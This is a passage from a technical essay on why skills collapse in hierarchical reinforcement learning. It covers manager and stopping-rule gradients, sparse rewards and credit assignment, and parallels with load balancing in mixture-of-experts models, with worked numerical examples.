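Theory points the same way for tasks with sparse rewards. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, analysed tasks with a single goal and no randomness in the outcomes of actions. They added skills to the agent's ordinary actions and defined two kinds of difficulty:

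$$J_{\text{learn}} = |A|\,\mathbb{E}[d(s)], \qquad J_{\text{explore}} = \mathbb{E}[-\log q(s)]$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and skills available, $d(s)$ is the length of the shortest solution from state $s$, and $q(s)$ is the probability that random choices reach the goal from $s$. The averages are over the starting states that matter.

With four moves and an average solution of 12 steps, the learning difficulty is $4 \times 12 = 48$. Adding four skills that cut the average to 6 steps gives $8 \times 6 = 48$, so learning is no easier. Each skill shortens the solutions but also gives the agent one more choice to evaluate in every state. Exploration has no fixed penalty for each added choice, and Li and colleagues proved that in some tasks skills make exploration easier but learning harder.

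How much skills help depends on whether solutions share patterns that a skill can capture. Li and colleagues measured this with an "incompressibility" score, which is close to 0 when solutions are highly regular and close to 1 when they look random. They then compared the experience that agents needed with and without learned skills:

| Task | Incompressibility | Experience needed with skills, as a share of that without |
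|---|---|---|
| Walking along a cliff edge | 0.00 | 0.000007 |
| Collecting two objects in a grid | 0.15 | 0.00023 |
| 8-puzzle (sliding tiles) | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2×2 Rubik's cube | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The ordering matches the theory, but there were only four tasks. Li and colleagues also recorded a share of 1 whenever skills failed to help, so the averages don't reflect any harm the skills did.

In an extreme case of the same theory, similar to the proof, a skill may be any policy, and the ideal is one skill that solves the task from every state. In the example with four moves, this skill reduces the learning difficulty from 48 to 5. A second copy would raise the difficulty to 6, but copies make random exploration easier. A random choice solves the task at once 20% of the time with one such skill among the four moves, and 96% of the time with 96 identical copies. However, finding that skill is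 as hard as solving the task. Distinct, partial skills are useful because an agent can find them sooner.

Two studies of NetHack, a dungeon game in which a successful run takes tens of thousands of turns, tested hierarchy with far more experience. Henaff and colleagues trained agents for 30 billion steps to maximise the game score. A hierarchical agent that learned only from this task reward did no better than single-level agents. Adding a reward for health to a single-level agent did not help either. The agent that did better had both a hierarchy and a separate reward for each skill, one for score and one for health. These results show that a hierarchy and a great deal of experience were not enough to improve on single-level agents, but they do not prove that the skills trained on the task reward had collapsed, since distinct but useless skills would give the same result.

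*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) went further by letting the manager mix five rewards. The task reward was for revealing new parts of the map, and the other four were for going back up a level, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience points. The manager set a weight for each reward, and one low-level policy acted to maximise the weighted sum, so each set of weights defined a different skill.

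Their motivation was an earlier result by Fruit and Lazaric, which splits an agent's total shortfall from optimal behaviour over $T$ steps into two parts:

$$\text{shortfall} = \text{manager's shortfall} + T\,(V^* - V^*_\Omega)$$

The first part is what the manager loses while it learns to use the skills. In the second, $V^*_\Omega$ is the best value any manager could achieve with those skills. The second part is zero if all the skills have collapsed onto the optimal policy. If they have collapsed onto a worse policy, it grows with every step, and the manager cannot reduce it by making better choices. A wider range of skills can shrink this part only if it includes better behaviour.

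Over 40 billion steps, the agent with mixed rewards learned more slowly at first but overtook the others after about 5 billion steps and finished ahead. It was the only one that regularly explored both early branches of the dungeon. Long-term planning did not seem to explain its success. In runs of 8 billion steps, Matthews and colleagues found that changing the manager's discount factor had little effect. Even with a factor near 0.99, which gives little weight to rewards more than a few hundred steps away, the hierarchical agent beat a single-level agent with a factor of 0.9995, whose horizon is about 20 times longer.

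Matthews and colleagues attribute the gain to better exploration, largely because they ruled out long-term planning. They did not measure exploration separately. They also found that performance generally rose as they gave the manager more rewards to mix, whereas Henaff and colleagues' method, which pursues one reward at a time, got worse as rewards were added. Some of the benefit came from the rewards themselves, since an agent without a manager also learned to revisit earlier levels when it earned a bonus for going back up, though it rarely got far down the main branch.

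## How little a sparse reward tells the manager

Although collapsed skills can be optimal, training could still push skills apart. In their paper on action disentanglement, Ahmad and colleagues argue that it fails to do so because sparse rewards arrive too rarely to give the manager enough guidance to keep the skills diverse. Judging that claim requires knowing what the manager learns when a reward does arrive.

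### The manager's gradient

Option-critic's original manager picks the skill with the highest estimated value. Many later methods give the manager a policy that learns by policy gradient, usually with a preference $h_z$ for each skill $z$ in each state. A *softmax* turns the preferences into probabilities:

$$p(z) = \frac{e^{h_z}}{\sum_{z'} e^{h_{z'}}}$$

Let $Q(z)$ be the expected return from choosing skill $z$ in this state, and let $V = \sum_z p(z)\,Q(z)$ be the average over the manager's choices. Raising $h_z$ increases $p(z)$ at the rate $p(z)(1-p(z))$ and lowers every other probability $p(z')$ at the rate $p(z)\,p(z')$. Adding up the effects on the average return gives

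$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial h_z} = p(z)\,Q(z) - p(z)\sum_{z'} p(z')\,Q(z') = p(z)\,\big[Q(z) - V\big]$$

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) has the same formula for single actions, with an extra factor for how often the agent visits the state.

Suppose the manager picks one of two skills for each whole episode, choosing each with probability 0.5. Skill 1 reaches the goal in 2% of episodes and skill 2 in 1%. Ignoring discounting, their values are 0.02 and 0.01, and $V$ is 0.015. The gradient is +0.0025 for skill 1 and −0.0025 for skill 2. If the success rates were 60% and 30%, the gradient would be thirty times as large.

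If the skills are identical, every $Q(z)$ equals $V$ and the gradient is zero, whether the manager uses the skills equally or picks one of them 97% of the time. This holds for any reward function, sparse or dense, because identical skills have the same expected return. The gradient is also zero for skills that behave differently but have equal values. If one skill leads through the north doorway, another leads through the south, and both succeed in 1% of episodes, the manager's gradient does nothing to keep them different.

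### Why chance has to separate the skills

The skills' own updates do not separate them either, at least on average. Take two skills with the same policy and the same stopping rule, and a manager that picks each half the time in every state. The policy gradient for the parameters of skill $\omega$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_\omega} = \sum_s d(s,\omega) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_\omega(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta_\omega}\, Q_U(s,\omega,a)$$

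where $d(s,\omega)$ reflects how often, and how early, skill $\omega$ is running in state $s$. Swapping the names of the two skills would leave the agent unchanged, so every term in this sum is the same for both. They receive the same expected update and are still identical afterwards. The same argument applies to their stopping rules. If training followed the expected updates exactly, the skills would never separate.

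Identical skills would not separate even in a task that needs two different ones. At the junction described earlier, only the manager can see the sign, so two specialised skills succeed twice as often as two identical ones. But while the skills are identical, the manager gains nothing by matching its choice to the sign. Each skill therefore runs equally often with the goal on either side, and going left and going right give it the same expected reward. The expected gradient is zero for both the manager and the skills.

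The same problem occurs elsewhere in machine learning. *SPARKLING* (2026) describes a "symmetry lock" in neural networks that researchers enlarge during training by copying existing parts. The copies receive identical gradients, stay identical and add no useful capacity. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) analyses a network with two subnetworks, called experts, and a router that divides the work between them. While the experts are identical, changing the router does not affect the output. In practice, small random differences in the starting parameters, or noise in the updates, break the symmetry.

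Skills separate by chance in the same way. Suppose skill 1 happens to become slightly more likely to go left at the junction. The manager can then earn more reward by choosing it when the sign points left. Skill 1 is therefore trained more often in episodes where going left succeeds, and the reward strengthens the difference. In Four Rooms, however, one skill can do the whole task, so a chance difference need not grow into useful specialisation.

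Noise affects the manager as well. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) writes out the update after a single choice. If the manager chose skill $c$, the step size is $\eta$ and the observed advantage is $A$, the preferences change by

$$\Delta h_c = \eta A\,(1 - p(c)), \qquad \Delta h_z = -\eta A\,p(z) \ \text{ for every other skill } z$$

Suppose four identical skills are equally likely and each succeeds in 1% of episodes. After a failure, $A$ is −0.01 and the chosen skill's preference falls by $0.0075\eta$. After a success, $A$ is 0.99 and the preference rises by $0.7425\eta$, which is 99 times as much. At a 1% success rate, these changes cancel on average. But the first success still favours whichever skill was running, even though it is no better than the others. That skill's probability rises from 25% to 27% with a step size of 0.1, and to 47% with a step size of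 1.

This noise arises because the manager credits the skill it picked, even when any other skill would have produced the same actions. An exact calculation would use the total probability of the observed actions, summed over all the skills that might have produced them:

$$\sum_z p(z) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z)$$

If the skills are identical, this sum does not depend on the manager's probabilities, so every update to the manager is zero. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that the simpler update, which credits only the chosen skill, is a good approximation when each action is likely under just one skill. The paper presents its method as a way to prevent collapse, but this approximation assumes that the skills already differ, so it cannot explain how they come to differ.

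### How long it takes to tell two skills apart

When skills do differ in value, the manager's updates favour the better one on average, but a sparse reward makes the difference hard to detect. Let two skills have success rates $q_1$ and $q_2$, and let each run for $n$ episodes. The standard error of the difference between their observed success rates is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q_1(1-q_1) + q_2(1-q_2)}{n}}$$

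A common rule of thumb asks for a difference of at least two standard errors. Setting $|q_1 - q_2| = 2\,\mathrm{SE}$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{4\,\big[q_1(1-q_1) + q_2(1-q_2)\big]}{(q_1-q_2)^2}$$

For success rates of 2% and 1%, this is $4 \times 0.0295 / 0.0001 = 1{,}180$ episodes per skill. The table compares other cases and lists the size of the manager's gradient when it uses both skills equally.

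| Success rates | Size of manager's gradient | Episodes needed per skill |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 0.075 | 20 |
| 20% and 10% | 0.025 | 100 |
| 2% and 1% | 0.0025 | 1,180 |
| 1.1% and 1.0% | 0.00025 | about 83,000 |
| 1% and 1% | 0 | no number is enough |

In the first three rows, one skill is twice as good as the other, but the number of episodes grows almost sixtyfold as success becomes rare. For comparison, Bacon and colleagues trained their Four Rooms agents for 1,000 episodes before moving the goal.

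A policy-gradient manager updates its preferences from the first episode, without waiting for a reliable difference, so these numbers indicate how long luck can outweigh real differences. After 100 episodes with each skill, the 2% skill has more successes than the 1% skill only about 60% of the time. Otherwise, the two are tied or the worse skill is ahead. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the skills stay fixed while the manager compares them. In joint training they keep changing, so the results of early episodes soon stop reflecting the current skills.

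### One reward for many choices

In the example, the manager made one choice per episode. Usually it makes many and receives only one reward, at the end, for all of them. Researchers call the problem of working out which decisions led to a result *credit assignment*.

An untrained agent might stumble on the goal in Four Rooms on its 400th move. If each skill stops with probability 0.5 after every move, the manager has made about 200 choices by then. The simplest way to assign credit is to give each choice the return that followed it, discounted by 0.99 per move. A choice made after 200 moves, which may have taken the agent through the right doorway, gets $0.99^{199}$, or 0.14. One made after 390 moves gets 0.91, even if it sent the agent on a detour. The first choice gets 0.02. Because these amounts depend only on timing, it takes many episodes to find out which choices make success more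 likely.

A critic can reduce the noise by estimating intermediate values, but its estimates also contain no information at first. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) explain in their survey, *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, that the agent must pass a late reward back through the whole sequence of actions to reach the first one that mattered. Long-lasting skills shorten this sequence for the manager, which may need only three choices to cover a route of 20 moves. The manager most needs this help early in training, but the skills are then neither long-lasting nor useful.

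Longer skills also leave the manager with fewer updates. On that 20-move route, the skills' policies can learn from 20 actions, but the manager can learn from only three choices.

Delay and sparsity are separate problems, though papers often conflate them. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes delayed rewards as ones that may depend on the agent's actions frequently but arrive late, and sparse tasks as ones in which the actions rarely affect the outcome. The untrained agent in Four Rooms has both problems. Most of its choices barely affect whether it finds the goal, and the reward for those that matter arrives much later.

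### More rewards without more information

If sparsity were the whole problem, adding rewards on every step would solve it. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple counterexample: add the same constant to every reward. The reward is no longer sparse, but the agent learns nothing new about which action to prefer. They propose measuring the information that an action carries about the return $G$:

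$$I(A; G \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(G \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(G \mid s)\big)\big]$$

The KL divergence measures how much the distribution of returns shifts once the action is known, much as the advantage measures the shift in the average return. If the manager uses two skills equally often and their success rates are 2% and 1%, the divergence is 0.0012 bits per episode. For success rates of 60% and 30%, it is 0.067 bits. For identical skills, it is zero under every reward function.

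If episodes end at the goal, too large a constant can make avoiding the goal more rewarding than reaching it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 per step adds up to 10 for an agent that avoids the goal forever, while the goal is worth only 1. The counterexample avoids this problem when every episode has the same length.

The same thing can happen with a cost instead of a bonus. Liu and Jing trained agents in Four Rooms with two rewards, the usual 1 at the goal and a cost of −1 on every move. If an agent reaches the goal on move $T$, the returns are

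$$G_{\text{goal}} = 0.99^{T-1}, \qquad G_{\text{cost}} = -\frac{1-0.99^{T}}{1-0.99} = 99\,G_{\text{goal}} - 100$$

One return is a rescaled version of the other, so both rank all policies identically. The penalty on every move makes the reward dense but adds no information about the route. The penalty can still change how learning proceeds, because it makes the advantages 99 times larger and means that value estimates starting at zero are too high rather than too low.

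A reward for getting closer to the goal adds information, because even a random agent can learn which moves help without ever reaching the goal. But this information is the same for every skill. If moving right is best in some cell, the reward favours moving right whichever skill is running. A more informative reward should therefore help all the skills find good behaviour sooner, which means the same move wherever only one move is best.

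Sparse rewards might even leave separate skills more different for a while. Liu and Jing point out that the first advantages in a sparse task come from a critic that has learned almost nothing, so the actions their skills settle on early are close to arbitrary. Two skills with separate policies can therefore end up with different actions by chance, though the differences may be useless or harmful.

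### Testing the claim about sparsity

Ahmad and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether sparse rewards cause collapse, because the rewards they used were not sparse. In their Overcooked kitchens, a delivered soup earned 20 points, and they added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as 3 points for putting an onion in the pot. Each soup takes three onions, so the agent would collect 9 points before delivering it. They added these intermediate rewards because they expected the agent to struggle without them, and they report no comparison of skills trained with and without them. Their remedy for collapse, an extra reward for skills that act differently, is separate from these intermediate rewards.

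The partner-aware paper by Ahmad and colleagues explains collapse by saying that nothing keeps skills with a shared reward distinct. This explanation does not involve sparsity. It fits the symmetry argument better, and it predicts that collapse can also occur when rewards are dense. Kamat and Precup (2020) observed this in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*. One of option-critic's two skills quickly took over in simulated walking and running tasks that reward progress on almost every step. Collapse therefore does not require sparse rewards, at least when it takes the form where one skill is used almost all the time.

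*Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay* (Romio, Melchiades and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. They trained a simulated robot arm on four tasks: reaching a point, pushing a box, sliding it beyond the arm's reach, and picking it up and moving it. Each episode lasted 50 steps, with a reward of 0 when the arm or box was at its target and −1 otherwise, so this is another reward that is almost never zero but carries little information. Their main learner was the version of option-critic in *Flexible Option Learning* (Klissarov and Precup, 2021), which updates all the skills the manager might have picked, not only the one it did.

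Romio and colleagues compared ordinary training with *hindsight* training, in which the algorithm revisits an episode, treats a position reached later as the original target, and recalculates the rewards. A failed attempt to reach one point then counts as a successful attempt to reach another. This fails for the box tasks if the arm never touches the box, because the box is at its substituted target throughout and every action counts as equally successful. They therefore skipped episodes in which the box did not move, and added a second reward for bringing the gripper to the box.

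With four skills, the results for this learner were:

| Tasks and training | Success rate | Share of the most used skill | Share of the least used skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, ordinary | 0% | 35.5% | 18.1% |
| Reaching, with hindsight | 100% | 39.5% | 9.5% |
| Three box tasks, with hindsight and gripper reward | 42–90% | 53.6–83.1% | 2.4–7.8% |

On the box tasks, ordinary training succeeded in 7% to 35% of episodes, and skill use stayed unstable throughout. Romio and colleagues report that agents that failed generally used their skills more evenly. When one skill accounts for 83.1% of use, the effective number of skills used is at most 1.9 out of 4. Skill use was thus less even when rewards were more informative, the opposite of what one would expect if a lack of guidance caused one skill to dominate.

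Romio and colleagues interpret the uneven use as specialisation. They argue that without successful episodes, no skill learns anything distinctive and the manager chooses almost at random. This supports a weaker version of the claim about sparsity, that skills stay close to their initial behaviour and do not specialise if the agent never succeeds. But this is not a loss of diversity, because the skills never became distinct. Nor is using untrained skills equally often a sign that the hierarchy is working well.

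The comparison has other limits. It measures how much the agent used each skill, not whether the skills behaved differently. If one skill has an 83% share, the other three could be useful specialists or near-copies of it. Hindsight training changed how often informative rewards arrived, but it also added practice with new targets and, for the box tasks, a new objective. Finally, averaging over runs can hide a dominant skill if skill 1 dominates in some runs and skill 2 in others. Kamat and Precup avoided this by ranking the skills within each run before averaging.

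Other experiments with sparse and dense rewards measured only performance. *Learning Options via Compression* (2022) tested option-critic with eight skills on tasks where the agent picks up objects in order. With three objects and a dense reward, its best average return was 2 out of a possible 3. With five objects and a sparse reward, it was 0 out of 1. The second task was also longer, so we can't attribute the drop to sparsity alone. *MDP Playground* (2019) varied reward density in a more controlled way, but for single-level agents. Denser rewards did not always help. One agent with a memory did worse as the number of rewarding states grew, possibly because it had more difficulty settling on one.

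No published experiment seems to have varied only the density of informative rewards and measured how different the skills became. Four Rooms would suit such an experiment. Researchers could train the same agent there with the goal reward alone and with an added reward for progress that leaves the best routes unchanged. They could then compare the skills' use and equal-weight divergence, first after the same number of episodes and then at the same level of return. The comparison at equal return matters because an agent with denser rewards learns faster, so its skills might look more alike only because it has learned more.

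## How one skill comes to do all the work

Suppose the manager chooses one skill per episode, and two skills have separated by chance, so that skill 1 now reaches the goal in 2% of its episodes and skill 2 in 1%. Skill 1 has the higher value, so the manager's updates shift probability towards it. Skill 1 then gets more practice and improves, so its value rises and the manager chooses it even more often. Skill 2 can still learn, but the manager chooses it less and less often.

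The table shows what each skill gets out of 10,000 manager choices while the success rates stay at 2% and 1%.

| Use of skills 1 and 2 | Trials of skill 1 | Successes | Trials of skill 2 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 90% and 10% | 9,000 | 180 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 99% and 1% | 9,900 | 198 | 100 | 1 |

Skill 1 begins with twice as many successes as skill 2 and ends with 198 times as many, although it is still only twice as good. In the last row, skill 2 has a 37% chance of never succeeding.

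The other skills get too little training sooner if the manager simply picks the one with the highest estimated value. Hyun, Choi and Kwak (2019), in *Disentangling Options with Hellinger Distance Regularizer*, trained option-critic agents with four skills and a manager that chose at random 1% of the time. If one skill has the highest estimated value in every state, such a manager picks each of the others about 25 times in every 10,000 choices.

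The skills' policy gradient has the same imbalance because it weights each skill's update by how often that skill runs. *Natural Option Critic* (2018) illustrates this with two states, where staying in one earns 1 per step and staying in the other earns 2. The initial settings favoured a skill that stayed in the lower-reward state. Option-critic was stuck there at first because the better alternative had so little weight in the updates. A version that rescaled the updates to remove this weighting escaped much sooner.

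### Why the weaker skill rarely recovers

Suppose the manager has two skills and chooses skill 2 with probability $p$. The gradient for skill 2's preference reduces to $p(1-p)\Delta$, where $\Delta = Q(2) - Q(1)$ is the difference in value. If skill 2 catches up with skill 1, so that both succeed in 2% of episodes, the gradient is zero, as it is for any two skills of equal value. The manager therefore doesn't go back to choosing skill 2 more often unless skill 2 overtakes skill 1.

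Even then, recovery is slow. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analysed a softmax choice between two fixed alternatives, which follows the same equation as the manager's expected updates:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\Delta$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ appears twice because a rarely chosen skill gets small updates to its preference, and a given change in preference moves a small probability less than a large one. Recovery time is therefore roughly $1/(2p\Delta)$ when $p$ starts out small. If skill 2 is better by a steady one percentage point and the step size is 1, its use returns to 50% after about 660 choices when it starts at 10%, 5,400 when it starts at 1%, and 51,000 when it starts at 0.1%. Recovery could take longer in joint training, since skill 1 would keep improving in the meantime.

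The loop can start even when the skills are equally good, at least in a simple model. Kiselev (2026) shows this for two alternatives in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*. Each choice raises the score of the chosen alternative with strength $a$, while both scores decay at rate $\gamma$. A softmax turns the scores into choice probabilities, which are more even at higher temperatures $T$. Equal use is stable as long as $a \le 2\gamma T$. Above that, any small difference grows until use settles in one of two lopsided states. With $\gamma = T = 1$, the split is 50–50 at $a = 1.9$, about 75–25 at $a = 2.2$, and 93–7 at $a = 3$.

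In this model, decay keeps the scores from diverging. The manager's policy gradient has no decay term, which corresponds to a threshold of zero. But Kiselev assumes that being chosen raises a score, which is true of skills only to the extent that practice raises their value.

### Why the skills also become alike

The loop explains why one skill dominates, but not why skills become similar. If each skill has a separate policy, the loop even works against similarity, because unpractised skills keep their random starting behaviour. Skills become similar because they share network layers and a reward.

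In Hyun and colleagues' Atari agents, all four skills shared one network up to its final outputs. Suppose a skill's preference for going right over left is the sum of a part that all skills share and a part of its own. Training skill 1 raises both parts from 0 to 2, so its preference is now 4 and it goes right 98% of the time. Skill 2 has never run, but the shared part has raised its preference to 2, so it would go right 88% of the time.

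Even skills with separate networks become alike if each gets enough practice, because the shared reward reinforces the same actions whichever skill is running.

Hyun and colleagues measured both how much the skills were used and how similar they were, so their results help distinguish the two problems. Their measure of difference, the Hellinger distance, is 0 when two skills have the same action probabilities and 1 when the probabilities don't overlap. In some runs they also rewarded the skills for being far apart.

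| Task and training | Share of most used skill | Average distance between skills |
|---|---|---|
| Hero (Atari), option-critic | 67% | 0.52 |
| Seaquest (Atari), option-critic | 100% | 0.29 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated running), option-critic | 100% | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah, with reward for distance | 100% | 1.00 |

In Hero, the agent used two skills almost all the time, and they had similar action probabilities in the game states that Hyun and colleagues show. In HalfCheetah, the agent used only one skill, even though the skills were far apart. Pushing them further apart did not bring the others into use, and the dominant skill took over after about 200,000 steps instead of 800,000. Kamat and Precup found that one skill still took over in a simulated walking task after they added a reward for acting differently. Dominance therefore does not depend on similarity, and fixing one problem may not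 fix the other.

The shares come from single runs, and results can vary a lot between runs. For a swimming task, Hyun and colleagues give two sets of figures for option-critic, with the top skill at 56% in one and 88% in the other. Large distances can also be misleading in tasks with continuous actions, because two skills that each choose from a narrow range can have a distance close to 1 even if their typical actions differ only slightly.

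There is less evidence on what causes the similarity. Average distances were 0.29 to 0.78 in the Atari games, where the skills shared layers, and 0.59 to 0.92 in the simulated movement tasks, where Hyun and colleagues describe the policy networks as parallel. This fits the idea that sharing layers makes skills similar, but the tasks and the kinds of action also differed, and no run varied layer sharing alone. Seaquest's low average might mean only that three unpractised skills resembled one another. Ahmad and colleagues did not test the effect of the shared reward separately.

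Shared layers may also help one skill dominate. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) studied an agent that had to learn a different action in each of two situations. When the situations shared a parameter, progress on one could set back the other, and the agent often learned them one at a time with a long plateau in between. Giving each situation its own parameters removed the problem, as did collecting experience with uniformly random actions. The situations were parts of a task, not skills, so the result is only suggestive evidence about skill collapse.

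### Entropy bonuses and random exploration

The obvious remedy for dominance is to reward the manager for varied choices by adding an entropy bonus, $\lambda H(p)$, to its objective. If the skills' values are fixed, the best probabilities are then

$$p(z) \propto e^{Q(z)/\lambda}$$

When two skills have equal values, the bonus pulls their use back to 50–50, which the plain gradient does not do. With success rates of 2% and 1% and $\lambda = 0.01$, the split is 73–27. But if skill 1 improves to 60% while skill 2 stays at 1%, the same bonus leaves skill 2 almost unused. Keeping skill 2 at 10% of use would take a $\lambda$ of about 0.27, which would lower the agent's success rate from 60% to 54%.

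Random exploration guarantees practice more directly. If a manager with four skills chooses at random 40% of the time, every skill gets at least 10% of the choices, but 30% go to skills with lower estimated value.

Neither remedy makes skills differ. The bonus depends only on the manager's probabilities, so using four identical skills equally often earns the maximum of 2 bits and loses no task reward. Giving skills more equal practice may even make them more alike, since they are all trained on the same task with the same reward. Kamat and Precup add that entropy bonuses work better for single actions than for skills, because single actions are distinct to begin with and skills may not be.

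An entropy bonus in every state can also discourage useful specialisation. In the junction example, where only the manager observes the sign, the manager could always pick the left-going skill for a left sign and the right-going skill for a right sign. It would then use both skills equally overall but receive no bonus, because each choice is certain. If it picked at random instead, it would receive the full bonus but fail half the time.

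Measuring the entropy of average skill use avoids this conflict. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) added an entropy term of this kind to a method that learns skills from recorded behaviour, because the method had settled on too few skills in early experiments. However, the term favours equal use even when one skill should be rare.

Results with entropy bonuses are mixed. In *Soft Options Critic*, Lobo and Jordan (2019) rewarded entropy in both the manager's choices and the skills' actions, and beat option-critic on most of the hierarchical tasks tested. Because they changed both levels, the gain can't be credited to the manager's bonus alone. In *OptionGAN*, Henderson, Chang and colleagues (2017) found that an entropy bonus made learning unstable when they trained skills from demonstrations. They used one set of penalties to spread use across the skills and another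 to make the skills differ.

### The same loop in mixture-of-experts networks

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts networks, which face a similar problem. In these networks, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many experts. *Robust Experts* (2025) describes how random starting weights give some experts higher scores before training. Those experts receive more inputs and improve, while others may receive no training signal. Henderson and colleagues treat a manager whose skills last one step as a router, and the router's gradient, like the manager's, is a probability multiplied by a difference from the average.

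The standard remedy is a load-balancing loss, which *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives for $n$ experts as

$$L_{\text{balance}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives and $P_i$ is the router's average probability for it. With four experts, the loss is 1 if both quantities are equal across experts and 3.76 if both are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. Another method raises the scores of underused experts and lowers those of overused ones after each batch, without adding a loss.

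The same penalty can help skills keep getting practice if $f_i$ and $P_i$ describe the manager's choices, but it has to be strong enough. In Kiselev's small network with a built-in bias towards one expert, weak penalties barely changed the load, while stronger ones made it much more even and also reduced the error. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (2022) instead rescales the updates so that experts suited to the same inputs learn at the same speed, however many inputs each receives. This breaks the loop, and the router then treats those experts almost equally.

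The conflict between varied choices and specialisation also arises in mixture-of-experts models. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), early systems balanced expert use within small batches, which often held text from a single field, so no expert could specialise in that field. Newer models such as Qwen3 balance use over a much larger batch. The equivalent for a manager is to balance skill use over many episodes while still letting the manager prefer one skill in each state.

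Equal use is harder to justify as a target for skills than for experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that balancing both prevents collapse and spreads work evenly over the hardware. The hardware purpose doesn't apply to a small set of skills, and a household robot should not open doors as often as it walks. In *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026), forcing equal use sometimes made training less likely to succeed even though equal use was correct for the data.

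Load balancing also does not make experts distinct. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) notes that the load-balancing loss is calculated from the router's statistics, not the experts' outputs, so it contains no information about which expert would have done better. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, argue that experts with overlapping training data receive similar updates and grow alike even when their loads are balanced. When they added a penalty for experts that respond alike to the same token, a 1.1-billion-parameter model predicted text better. This is some of the best evidence that dominance and similarity need separate remedies, although it comes from language models.

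Balancing may also help skills less because they learn less from each trial. A language model learns from the correct next token every time, even when its prediction was wrong. A skill that fails under a sparse reward learns almost nothing about what would have worked. In Schaul and colleagues' simple choice task, the size of the update is proportional to $1-u$ when the agent is given the right answer and to $u(1-u)$ when it learns from reward, where $u$ is its success rate. At a success rate of 1%, the update from reward is 100 times smaller. If a balanced manager gives a weak skill 1,000 trials at that success rate, only about ten will reach the goal.

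## How the learned stopping rule goes wrong

A skill gets more practice when the manager chooses it more often and when it runs longer each time. In option-critic, the stopping rule sets how long a skill runs, and the agent learns this rule from the task reward too. Learning it this way can shrink all the skills to about one step, which is called termination collapse. It can also shorten only the weaker skills, which helps the strongest one take over.

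### The stopping-rule gradient

Option-critic's value for arriving in state $s'$ with skill $\omega$ running can be rearranged as

$$U(\omega,s') = Q_\Omega(s',\omega) - \beta_\omega(s')\,A_\Omega(s',\omega)$$

If the skill is worth less than a fresh choice by the manager, its advantage $A_\Omega$ is negative, and a higher stopping probability $\beta_\omega$ raises the arrival value. Changing the stopping probability in one state also changes the values of earlier states. Bacon and colleagues proved that all these effects add up to

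$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \vartheta} = -\sum_{s',\omega} d(s',\omega)\,\frac{\partial \beta_\omega(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,A_\Omega(s',\omega)$$

Here $\vartheta$ stands for the stopping rule's parameters, and $d(s',\omega)$ reflects how often, and how early, the agent arrives in $s'$ with skill $\omega$ running. In practice, the agent makes one small update per arrival:

$$\vartheta \leftarrow \vartheta - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \beta_\omega(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,A_\Omega(s',\omega)$$

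Training makes a skill more likely to stop in states where continuing it has a lower value than choosing again, and less likely to stop where continuing has a higher value.

The second case hardly ever arises. If the manager always picks the skill with the highest value, then $V_\Omega$ is that highest value, and no skill can exceed it. As Liu and Jing point out, the update can only raise stopping probabilities. Occasional random choices change this little. Suppose two skills are worth 0.50 and 0.40, and the manager picks the better one 95% of the time. Then $V_\Omega$ is 0.495, so the better skill's advantage is +0.005 and the other's is −0.095. The push towards stopping is therefore 19 times as strong as the push towards continuing.

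The imbalance exists because stopping a skill carries no penalty. A manager that gets control back can pick the same skill again, so making a skill last longer does not raise the return.

### One rule, two failures

Suppose two skills are both worth 0.50 in some cell. Each time the agent arrives there, the critic's estimate for each skill is independently 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, with equal probability. The manager picks the skill with the higher estimate.

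In a quarter of arrivals, the running skill looks worse than the other (0.45 against 0.55), so its estimated advantage is −0.10. In another quarter it looks better, and in the remaining half the two look equal; in both cases its estimated advantage is zero. The average estimate is therefore −0.025, although the true advantage is zero. Errors that make the running skill look worse raise its chance of stopping, and errors that make it look better never offset this. The same happens to the other skill when it is running.

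The stopping probability in a cell rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after about 2,100 arrivals if each cell has its own stopping parameter, passed through a sigmoid, and the step size is option-critic's usual 0.25. If this happens in every cell, the average skill duration falls from 2 steps to 1.1. Even a skill that is truly better by 0.02 has an average estimated advantage of −0.02 under the same noise, so its duration shrinks too.

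*The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) names noisy value estimates as one cause of termination collapse. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) reports the collapse in Atari games, where the average stopping probability quickly rose to 100% in agents without a remedy.

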